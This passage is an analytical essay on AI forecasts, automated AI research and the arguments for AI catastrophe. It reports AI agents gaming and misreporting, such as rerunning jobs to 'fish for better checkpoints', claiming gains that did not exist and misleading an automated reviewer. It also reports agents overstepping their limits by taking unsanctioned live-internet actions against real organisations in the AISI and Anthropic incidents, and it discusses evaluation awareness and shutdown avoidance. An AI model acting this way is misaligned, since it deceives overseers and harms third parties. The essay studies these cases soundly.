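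The panel's record suggests that its dates are too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. A model reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. That meant solving only five of the 15 problems, but the median expert had expected it to take five more years. We also can't tell from LEAP's dates which bottleneck the panelists have in mind. Someone might say 2050 because they think an idea is missing, or because they expect it to take that long to lower running costs and automate the last few occupations.

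### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues begin where these forecasts stop. Their starting point is a lower bar than LEAP's, a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. Their endpoint, artificial superintelligence (ASI), would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. They describe four routes between the two, which could run in parallel:

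- *Scaling* adds computing power, data and larger models. The obstacle is engineering, and it is unclear how much ability each increase will buy.
- *A paradigm shift* replaces the basic design. Genewein and colleagues consider its effects nearly impossible to predict.
- *Collectives* join many human-level systems into something like a company or a research field. Making the copies is engineering, but researchers understand little about how large groups of agents behave.
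- *Recursive improvement* has AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. There is no past case to fit a forecast to.

Much could happen on the first route without any new idea. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and more efficient software will cut the computing cost of a given AI task at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years. Anyone could then afford efforts as large as those behind the recent mathematical discoveries. But lower costs would not give AI an ability that no current system has at any price, so much depends on whether AI can do research that finds new methods.

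### Whether AI can find the ideas

If machines can search for ideas, overcoming a conceptual bottleneck depends partly on computing power. The harder each attempt is to check, the less computing power helps. Suppose, with invented figures, that each attempt at a problem has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing the missing idea. If generating and checking an attempt automatically costs $20, the search costs $200,000 on average. If an expert needs a day to judge each attempt, the search takes an average of 10,000 working days, or about 40 years for one person. Mathematics is close to the first case. In AI research, the difficulty of checking varies. Anyone can time a training program to see whether it is faster, but nobody can quickly tell whether a new design would keep improving at a thousand times the scale.

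Researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) expected AI to automate engineering sooner than the generation of ideas. Test results in 2026 have mostly matched that expectation.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the most direct test, by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI chose a recent human-invented method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. It gave two models that had never seen the paper describing that method 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, a strong existing method to beat, and no internet access. The models had to think of an improvement, program it, test it and write it up. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and at equal running times the figure was 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement,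 although the model claimed one.

Sol's small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Both models also repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance, and recognized in their notes that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone who delegated research to these models would have had to check all of it, which adds work to the search.

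The result counts against an early takeover of research by AI, and so against Demski's 2029 estimate, but it less clearly shows a lack of ideas. The method was probably in the training data of two newer models, and they still did not fully match the original result. The models therefore had trouble carrying out an idea as well as having one. The comparison was also demanding, because the human method had worked well enough to publish, and many human researchers with the same budget would have found nothing as good. Owen and Bye tested only one method, and they think that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

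In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a looser task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave an agent six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and computers for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would grade conference submissions. The agents had completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

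Some parts of the agents' work were weaker than its originality, on which the two papers scored 3 and 2 out of 4. The directions the agents first proposed closely resembled those of the human authors, but they rejected their best proposals after testing them on small or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text instead of redesigning the experiments. A second run of one question with a different model and different supporting software went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

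These agents mainly lacked judgment about when evidence is good enough and when to start again. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree on whether to call this a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of a conclusion. The result fits Demski's view if developers can train judgment the way they trained programming, and Benson-Tilsen's if judgment needs something that current models lack. Two papers are too few to decide between these views, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's writing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting rapid self-improvement, which is why they recruited collaborators who did not share their expectations.

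AI does much better when a number defines success. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Fable 5 set a speed record for training a small image classifier, and also exploited loopholes in the rules. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes a system that made one piece of low-level code more than 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the task said its strategy resembled the best human ones "but executed better". For comparison, the same essay cites a human idea called Muon, a new way of adjusting a network's settings during training, which cut the time for a standard language-model exercise by 21 percent in October 2024.

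None of this evidence bears much on Byrnes's scenario. If an agent fails to invent a modest improvement to language models, we learn little about how soon a person or a later machine will think of a different kind of learning.

### Faster research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. On the assessment's central measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses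 that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps about 80 percent, but thinks other causes contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. This might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The difference matters when judging whether the doubling holds across the whole field. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

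METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and it measures how fast models improve, not where the improvements come from. More experiments, fewer bugs and many small refinements could double the pace of improvement without a new idea as important as the transformer. The assessment therefore favors the view that refinement can still produce a lot of progress, and it makes forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon more credible than they were in 2025. It doesn't show that refinement will lead to general intelligence. LeCun, Marcus and Byrnes could each accept the whole finding and still say that Anthropic is making faster progress with the wrong approach.

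Kapoor and Narayanan appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to explain why a large speed-up in some tasks can have a modest overall effect. If a fraction *p* of the work goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole goes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*)

times faster. If AI did half of research a hundred times faster, the whole would go only about twice as fast. At nine tenths it would go about nine times as fast. A doubling like the one METR found is thus compatible with half of research work having hardly changed, and the unchanged half could be the part that requires judgment.

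### Naam's case against a runaway

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI helps to improve AI but doubts that the process can sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. In the simplest model of this feedback, each gain produces a further gain *k* times its size. If *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*) times the first gain, and if *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. On Naam's estimate, *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, so the feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent to the first gain.

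Part of the case rests on OpenAI data reported in Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026). The company's use of AI per researcher, measured by the amount of text its models processed, rose 124-fold, while experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. Naam also argues that running more agents in parallel mostly speeds up work and does much less to help them solve harder problems. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly concludes that friction and repetition grow as a company adds agents and computing power.

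The number of experiments probably understates the benefit. Experiments need chips, so their number cannot rise as fast as the amount of text that agents read and write, and ten well-chosen experiments can be more useful than sixteen poor ones. Naam's September essay also argued there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's assessment, published six weeks later, found some at Anthropic. This weakens Naam's case but doesn't refute it, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still raise the pace once. Repeated increases, each arriving sooner than the last, would be much stronger evidence of a runaway loop.

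Estimates of the feedback also vary widely. Li and colleagues, working from a published range, found a 74 percent chance that it is strong enough for a runaway, whereas Naam's central estimate is far below that threshold. Naam calls the estimate tentative, asks for better data, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

Toby Ord's mathematical study, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives some support to each side. Ord shows that growth toward infinity at a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. It requires the time for each pass through the loop to shrink rapidly toward zero, which is difficult if every pass includes months of training a new model. But growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date. So progress could become much faster than today's even if Naam is right that nothing will explode.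 Noah Smith, the economics blogger who republished both of Naam's essays, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, because steady progress at the current rate would make AI superhuman in most respects.

Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* shares many of Naam's doubts, but it makes the objection most relevant to missing ideas. It objects that diminishing returns apply to improving the current design, and self-improving systems might escape them by finding a different one. Naam also leaves this open, saying that the harder question is whether groups of agents can produce conceptual breakthroughs. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the models of mid-2026 could not reliably produce such breakthroughs in AI research, while the proofs of that autumn show that AI can find deep ideas where a computer can check the answer. If a system found a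 new design, Naam's estimate would no longer apply, because the strength of the feedback would have to be measured again.

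## How the arguments for AI catastrophe divide

People who expect a catastrophe from AI disagree about how it would happen, and evidence about one route is often irrelevant to another. Five arguments account for most of the debate. AI might help someone make a biological weapon. It might make cyberattacks far more damaging. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended. A superintelligence might take over by means nobody can name in advance. Or people might lose influence little by little as AI takes over their work, without any attack.

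Most links in these chains depend on how people, companies and AI systems behave, so asking whether known physics permits them doesn't help much. A more useful middle grade is *extrapolated*, for a link that extends something people have observed to a scale or setting where nobody has seen it. *Demonstrated* keeps its earlier meaning, and a link is *undiscovered* if it depends on a method or fact that nobody has found.

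### Help with biological weapons

Natural epidemics have killed millions of people, and specialists already know how to grow dangerous pathogens. The argument is that AI will give many more people the same abilities.

| Link | Grade |
|---|---|
| AI models know much of what a specialist knows | Demonstrated, on written tests |
| That knowledge lets an untrained person do the laboratory work | Extrapolated |
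| The person also finds materials and a workplace, finishes every step and escapes notice | Extrapolated |
| For a new kind of weapon, someone designs an agent that works as intended | Undiscovered |

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps untrained people with the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading AI models of the time without their safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

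So few participants succeeded that the trial is only weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks and usually got further before they stopped. Combining all the tasks in a statistical model gives an estimated gain on a typical task of a factor of 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling, but they count against the fear that a chatbot of 2025 could turn novices into specialists. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that people learn laboratory technique more easily by watching than by reading.

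A real attempt would be harder than the trial, which left out finding materials and setting up a laboratory. But the models it tested are well over a year old, and developers rate newer ones higher. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. These judgments are compatible with the trial's results because they concern stronger models and people with some training or money.

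*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which participants used the next model to write research reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to misidentify small variations on existing work as new ideas. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of the threshold for novel weapons, but doubts that tests like this would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

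For known weapons, the step most likely to fail is the practical work by people without expert training, and better models could help them succeed without any new idea. Attempts to make novel weapons are most likely to fail at the design step.

### Cyberattack

This chain starts with AI finding flaws in software, which it now does in bulk. Attackers then have to turn the flaws into working attacks before defenders install the fixes. They also have to hit many important systems at about the same time and do damage that outlasts the repairs. The first two steps have been demonstrated, but the last two are extrapolated from smaller attacks.

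Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that the company's count of newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. The flaws that AI finds tend to be serious. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that half of them can let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine. But Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had used only about 1 percent of the AI-discovered flaws by late July. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck told Poireault that AI was, for now, helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

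A small percentage of exploited flaws is limited reassurance when the total is growing, because the number exploited doubles if the total doubles and the percentage stays the same. The number of fixes issued is also a poor measure of safety, because a fix can help attackers. Google's analysts attribute the rise in attacks mainly to attackers quickly exploiting dangerous flaws, rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to software makers. They think attackers may be using AI to compare a program before and after a fix. The comparison shows where the flaw was, and anyone who hasn't installed the fix still has it.

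Defenders may have very little time to install fixes. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks on decoys that VulnCheck set up with a medical records program that an estimated 100,000 providers use. Five flaws entered the public catalog on 8 November 2026, and attackers began exploiting them within 24 hours. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses. The decoys don't measure how many real clinics were harmed, but the speed of the attacks shows that installing fixes monthly is too slow.

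The weakest step in this argument is the claim that the damage would outlast the repairs, and none of these figures bear on it. An attack that disabled many hospitals and power stations at once could kill a great many people. But operators can usually restore computers from backups. To cause a catastrophe as large as those in the other arguments, an attack would have to prevent that or do its harm before the repairs were finished. The unpublished weaknesses in encryption that AI companies reported in December might provide another way to cause one.

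### Misaligned goals

Developers train a model partly by rewarding it for a score that stands in for what they want. The model can learn to raise the score in ways they didn't want, which researchers call *reward hacking*, and it can hide what it is doing. Researchers have demonstrated both behaviors within single tasks. The argument for catastrophe depends on extrapolating from these results to a more capable model, which could develop a lasting goal of its own and then seek power so that nobody can interfere.

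Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, recorded both demonstrated behaviors. They had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train small models to behave better, then scanned the agents' work and written reasoning for signs of cheating. They confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent, with some attempts involving more than one kind. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping random variation would raise the score. In ten, it built training data to imitate the test, and in eight it tried to mislead an automated reviewer about a forbidden plan. One agent reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. These agents were not trying hard to escape detection, so the low rate may not hold for a model that is.

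A more serious case occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its staff asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. They deliberately left internet access on, and safeguards against misuse were off. The institute reports that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) traces the Mythos 5 actions to nine of that model's 43 runs, or 21 percent, so only one of the other 79 runs involved unsanctioned action.

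In the worst case, Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real project to go along with its plan to reach its target through software that others rely on. According to the institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The testers are unsure how far the model realized it was dealing with real people.

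Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as severe. In most of those records, the model would not have had the same opportunity, so we can't conclude that the chance of such a case is four in 481 million.

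In all these cases the model was still working on the task people had given it, but it used means they had not allowed to get protected data or a higher score. The evidence does not show any aim that outlasted the task. The worrying extrapolation is that almost any long task gives a model some reason to acquire accounts, money or access. Mythos 5 opened an account for this kind of reason. But using an account for one exercise is very different from building up power over months in order to keep it.

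Direct tests for sabotage have been more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* describes a test of whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. The testers confirmed no sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help. All four models are older than Mythos 5. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic also judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, unnoticed misalignment across many settings. The company concedes that its models may be better at covert action than it believes, and that relevant abilities may change suddenly with scale.

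Tests also become less informative when a model can recognize them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a choice in 43 percent of its audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 percent for Opus 5, an earlier model. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes behavior. Without that estimate, good behavior in an audit is weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere. The claim that a model would have a lasting goal is still the weakest step in the argument, but researchers have not ruled it out.

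### Takeover by means nobody can name

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They don't think they need to say how. A person playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without predicting any of its moves, and would have to play as well as the program to predict them all.

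Failing to think of a method is indeed poor evidence that none exists, as the mathematical proofs of 2026 showed. A program also doesn't have to be better at everything to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* points out that Stockfish, a leading chess engine, misjudges certain drawn positions as wins, yet can easily beat any human player.

But chess players start with equal forces. Strength in chess is measurable in Elo points, and a player who is *d* points stronger can expect a score of

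1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the program AlphaZero at about 3,500 points. The best people are at about 2,800, so AlphaZero could expect to score 98 percent against them. The same essay values a pawn at roughly 200 points. If that held for larger handicaps, a head start of three and a half pawns would make the match even. People would start a conflict with an AI in possession of the factories, armies and power stations. Nobody knows how much that advantage is worth, or whether people would already have handed much of it over.

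A prediction that gives an outcome without the steps leading to it needs some other support. Predictions about chess rest on an enormous record of games played under fixed rules. Climate scientists can forecast the temperature in 2100 without forecasting the weather, because they understand how the Earth gains and loses heat and have checked their models against the past. We have no record of fights between humanity and a superintelligence, and no tested theory of how one would go.

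The argument also leaves little to test. If its defenders never have to name a method, ruling out one method after another doesn't count against them, and neither does each year without a takeover. Some of its premises can be tested, such as whether models form lasting goals, or how large a handicap people need to hold off increasingly strong systems in realistic contests. But a skeptic who accepted all the evidence on goals could still doubt that a system would have the means to take over.

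In this chain, building a superintelligence is extrapolated at best, and undiscovered if it needs a new paradigm. The claim that it would be hostile or indifferent to people is extrapolated from much milder misbehavior. The means of takeover are undiscovered by definition, and they are the weakest step in the argument. The argument gives more guidance than Bostrom's urn because it at least identifies the technology to worry about, but it can't justify a probability close to certainty.

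### Gradual loss of human influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no sudden jump in ability and no plot by machines. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and for over a century about 60 percent of its output has gone to pay for labor. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of others earn a living by growing, moving and selling it. If machines did all of that work, most of the money would no longer go to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want.

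The chain has five links:

1. AI does most intellectual work better or more cheaply than people. This is demonstrated for some tasks and extrapolated for the rest.
2. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to those that don't, which extrapolates from ordinary competition.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, and workers and consumers lose their bargaining power. This too is extrapolated, since the share has so far been stable.
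4. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. This is extrapolated.
5. People fail to reverse the process while they still can. This is extrapolated, and it is the weakest link.

If known methods can produce the AI in the first link, no link depends on a new discovery. Labor's share of income stayed steady through the spread of electricity and computers, which is evidence against the third link. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI may be able to do the harder ones too. They add that people may stop training for jobs they expect to lose, which would speed up the change.

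People's living standards could rise for a long time while their influence fell. Suppose, with invented figures, that the economy grows tenfold and labor's share drops from 60 to 10 percent. Total wages would be about 1.7 times as high, but workers would be a minor part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In the *absolute* kind, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people cannot meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path from widespread use of AI to lost jobs and then to poverty. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after AI is in use.

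Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and leave out resistance. People who see their livelihoods disappearing organize, vote, strike and sometimes fight, so events may take a different course or reverse. The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to sway politics and public opinion. But that answer assumes the companies win, and Jedlička is right that the outcome of such a struggle is hard to extrapolate from economic trends. Resistance wouldn't necessarily make the world safe, either. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause severe upheaval before the technology arrives.

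### Whether alignment needs a discovery

A safeguard can wait on a discovery just as a hazard can. The safeguards against cyberattack are mostly familiar, and the problem is to find flaws, fix them and update systems faster than attackers work. Filters that stop a model from answering dangerous biology questions are also engineering, because developers can measure their mistakes and adjust them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology. A filter works only while the developer controls the model, so it can't be the only defense.

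Alignment, the main safeguard against misaligned goals and takeover, is much more disputed. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody understands these systems well enough to choose their goals, and that more of the same work won't provide that understanding. They also argue that alignment has to work on the first system able to defeat its makers, because a failure would leave no one to try again. Kraus (2025) recalls in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced a new strategy for his and Soares's institute called "death with dignity", on the grounds that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem.

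LeCun thinks ordinary engineering will be enough to make AI safe. He compares demands for AI safety rules now to someone in 1925 demanding safety rules for jets that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans. Nobody could have made such aircraft safe before the turbojet existed, and afterward it took decades of careful refinement but no secret formula. The comparison assumes that powerful AI still depends on an invention as basic as the turbojet, and that engineers can learn from AI failures as they did from air crashes. Aviation's record is much less encouraging if a serious AI failure could leave nobody to investigate it.

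Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that part of alignment is engineering. They chose ten known failures, including deception, flattery (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and reward hacking, and gave their agents small open models to improve. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and none could copy answers from a stronger model. The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on three to five tests, which falls to zero if any test shows no gain.

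The best methods reduced all ten failures. The gains carried over to a test the agents had never seen, to longer simulated conversations in almost every case, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent's work cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher's. But the comparison is biased toward the agents, because the researchers had at most eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

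The agents also reduced flattery without eliminating it. In comparison runs, they closed about a quarter of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours working on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, and brought its alignment score to 65 percent. Anthropic's full training brought the released version to 72 percent. Sonnet 5's result is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but both scores cover only the same ten failures.

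These known failures have all the signs of an engineering problem. Researchers have reduced them and measured how much remains, and a team can budget for fixing the rest. None of this is true of a failure that nobody has seen, or one that appears only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues make the same point, and warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get. They did not test whether the gains survive long further training.

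Having AI do the harder research creates another risk. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of this research have no clear test of success, so human and AI reviewers may miss the same errors. Developers could then release a dangerous system, honestly believing it was safe, even if no AI had sabotaged the work.

Fixing known failures may also prevent unknown ones. The gains on unseen tests give some support for this, though training against a single test did not carry over to others. On present evidence, aligning today's models is mostly engineering, while aligning systems whose work people can't check still requires at least one new idea.

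### Hazard against safeguard

| | Safeguard needs engineering | Safeguard needs a discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazard needs engineering** | Cyberattack; known biological weapons | Misaligned goals; gradual loss of influence |
| **Hazard needs a discovery** | Novel biological weapons | Takeover by means nobody can name |

Novel biological weapons are on the left because some defenses, such as protective masks and clean indoor air, work without anyone knowing the pathogen in advance. Misaligned goals are in the top row because any that arise will be a by-product of training, so nobody has to invent them. If today's methods lead to powerful AI, developers could produce misaligned goals just by continuing to use those methods. LeCun would move misaligned goals to the bottom left, since he expects powerful AI to need a new design and alignment to need only careful work.

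Gradual loss of influence is at the top right because Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. The missing idea is political or economic. A reader who thinks ordinary taxes, laws and elections can handle the problem would place it further left.

The top right cell is the worst because the hazard can be scheduled, while its safeguard waits on an idea that nobody can schedule. Suppose, with invented figures, that the hazard is six years away and the idea has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year. The chance that the idea comes in time is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. If the safeguard also takes two years to put into use, the chance of having it ready in time is 34 percent. More money can bring the hazard closer, and companies have a commercial reason to spend it, but nobody can be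 sure that more money will produce the idea. If faster engineering cuts the six years to three and the search for the safeguard doesn't speed up, the chance of having the idea in time falls from 47 percent to 27 percent.

The other cells leave people with better options. When the hazard and the safeguard both need only engineering, defenders can spend more and finish first. When only the hazard needs a discovery, it might arrive in any year, but defenders can start work now and know roughly when they will finish. When both need discoveries that are equally likely in any given year, the odds of the safeguard coming first are about even, and they stay even if research speeds up equally on both sides.

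In the worst cell, slowing the engineering has the most easily calculated effect of any measure. Delaying the hazard from six years away to twelve raises the chance of finding the idea in time from 47 to 72 percent, if people keep searching at the same rate. A delay would help less if researchers can find the idea only by studying more powerful systems, as LeCun's comparison implies.

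## Which evidence should move a skeptic

Most people who think an AI catastrophe is very unlikely doubt one or two steps in the argument, so evidence about the other steps can reasonably leave them unmoved. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI and asked them to find evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) traces much of the dispute to four questions: how soon AI will far surpass people in every relevant area, how often it will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone will stay difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond.

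### Four links a skeptic can doubt

Suppose, with invented figures, that a skeptic gives a 90 percent chance that AI far more capable than people will exist by 2100. The skeptic gives a 10 percent chance that it would then have goals that call for mass killing, a 5 percent chance that it would then have the means to kill everyone, and a 20 percent chance that people would then fail to stop it. The product is 0.09 percent. Proof that such AI is coming would raise the product only to 0.1 percent, because the skeptic already expected such AI. Proof that the means exist would raise it twentyfold, to 1.8 percent.

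The skeptics in the study roughly fit this pattern. Their median forecast was a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at intellectual work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas, slightly above the worried group's 88 percent. But their median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. Skeptics thought that many important tasks would still need people, and that AI's physical skills would lag behind its intellectual ones.

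Someone who thinks AI will stay too unreliable, expensive or clumsy is doubting the engineering, so demonstrations and trends should change their mind. Relevant evidence would include AI finishing longer tasks without error, or the price of the same work falling. The study's example was a robot that can follow written instructions to assemble a detailed model car.

Someone who thinks today's methods lack an essential idea can consistently remain skeptical as the same trends continue. They should change their mind if researchers find that idea, find part of it, or start making discoveries faster. Two skeptics said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data in ways similar to people. For them, a weak system that learned this way should be better evidence than a strong one that had only been trained on more text. AI that regularly invented better training methods would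 also be evidence, but the models that Epoch AI tested in 2026 could not match even one recent human method.

The skeptics argued that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would require killing people, and that violence and deception have drawbacks for an AI too. The worried group replied that gathering resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal (*instrumental convergence*). Yet four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing this tendency would not have moved the median member of either group. One worried participant thought such examples were not very difficult to produce. A skeptic should want evidence that is harder to stage, such as a model that keeps a goal after its task has ended, hides it, and pursues it across unrelated tasks. The unsanctioned actions of 2026 did not meet that standard, because the models were still working on the tasks people had given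 them.

Evidence about the means of mass death need not involve AI. A costed plan for a mirror bacterium would be one example. One question in the study was whether a panel of top superforecasters would come to think it at least 90 percent likely that a technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100. The median skeptic would put the risk from AI at 0.75 percent if the panel did and 0.19 percent if it did not. The median worried participant's estimate would not change, perhaps because worried participants already assumed that a capable enough AI would find a way to cause extinction.

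The difficulty of killing everyone explains only some of the disagreement. Asked whether AI would kill more than 60 percent of people within five years, the median skeptic gave a probability of 1 percent, about ten times their figure for an existential catastrophe. The median worried participant gave 32 percent.

Skeptics also expect people to react once AI starts doing harm, and the best evidence against that would be a disaster followed by a worse one. In the study's version, AI first causes at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage within three days, and then, within three years, at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The second disaster would show that people had a warning and did not, or could not, use it. The median skeptic put the risk of existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and would raise it to 1.3 percent if both disasters happened, but gave that only a 0.25 percent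 chance.

### How far one observation should move an estimate

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is how probable it is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. It multiplies the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of a question about as informative as the median skeptic's best one. The skeptic starts at a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and gives the question a 20 percent chance of a yes. A yes raises the estimate to 3.37 percent and a no lowers it to 0.41 percent. For these estimates to be consistent, the skeptic must think a yes is about 67 percent likely if a catastrophe is coming and about 20 percent likely if it is not, a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. For a no, the figures are about 33 and 80 percent, a ratio of 0.41.

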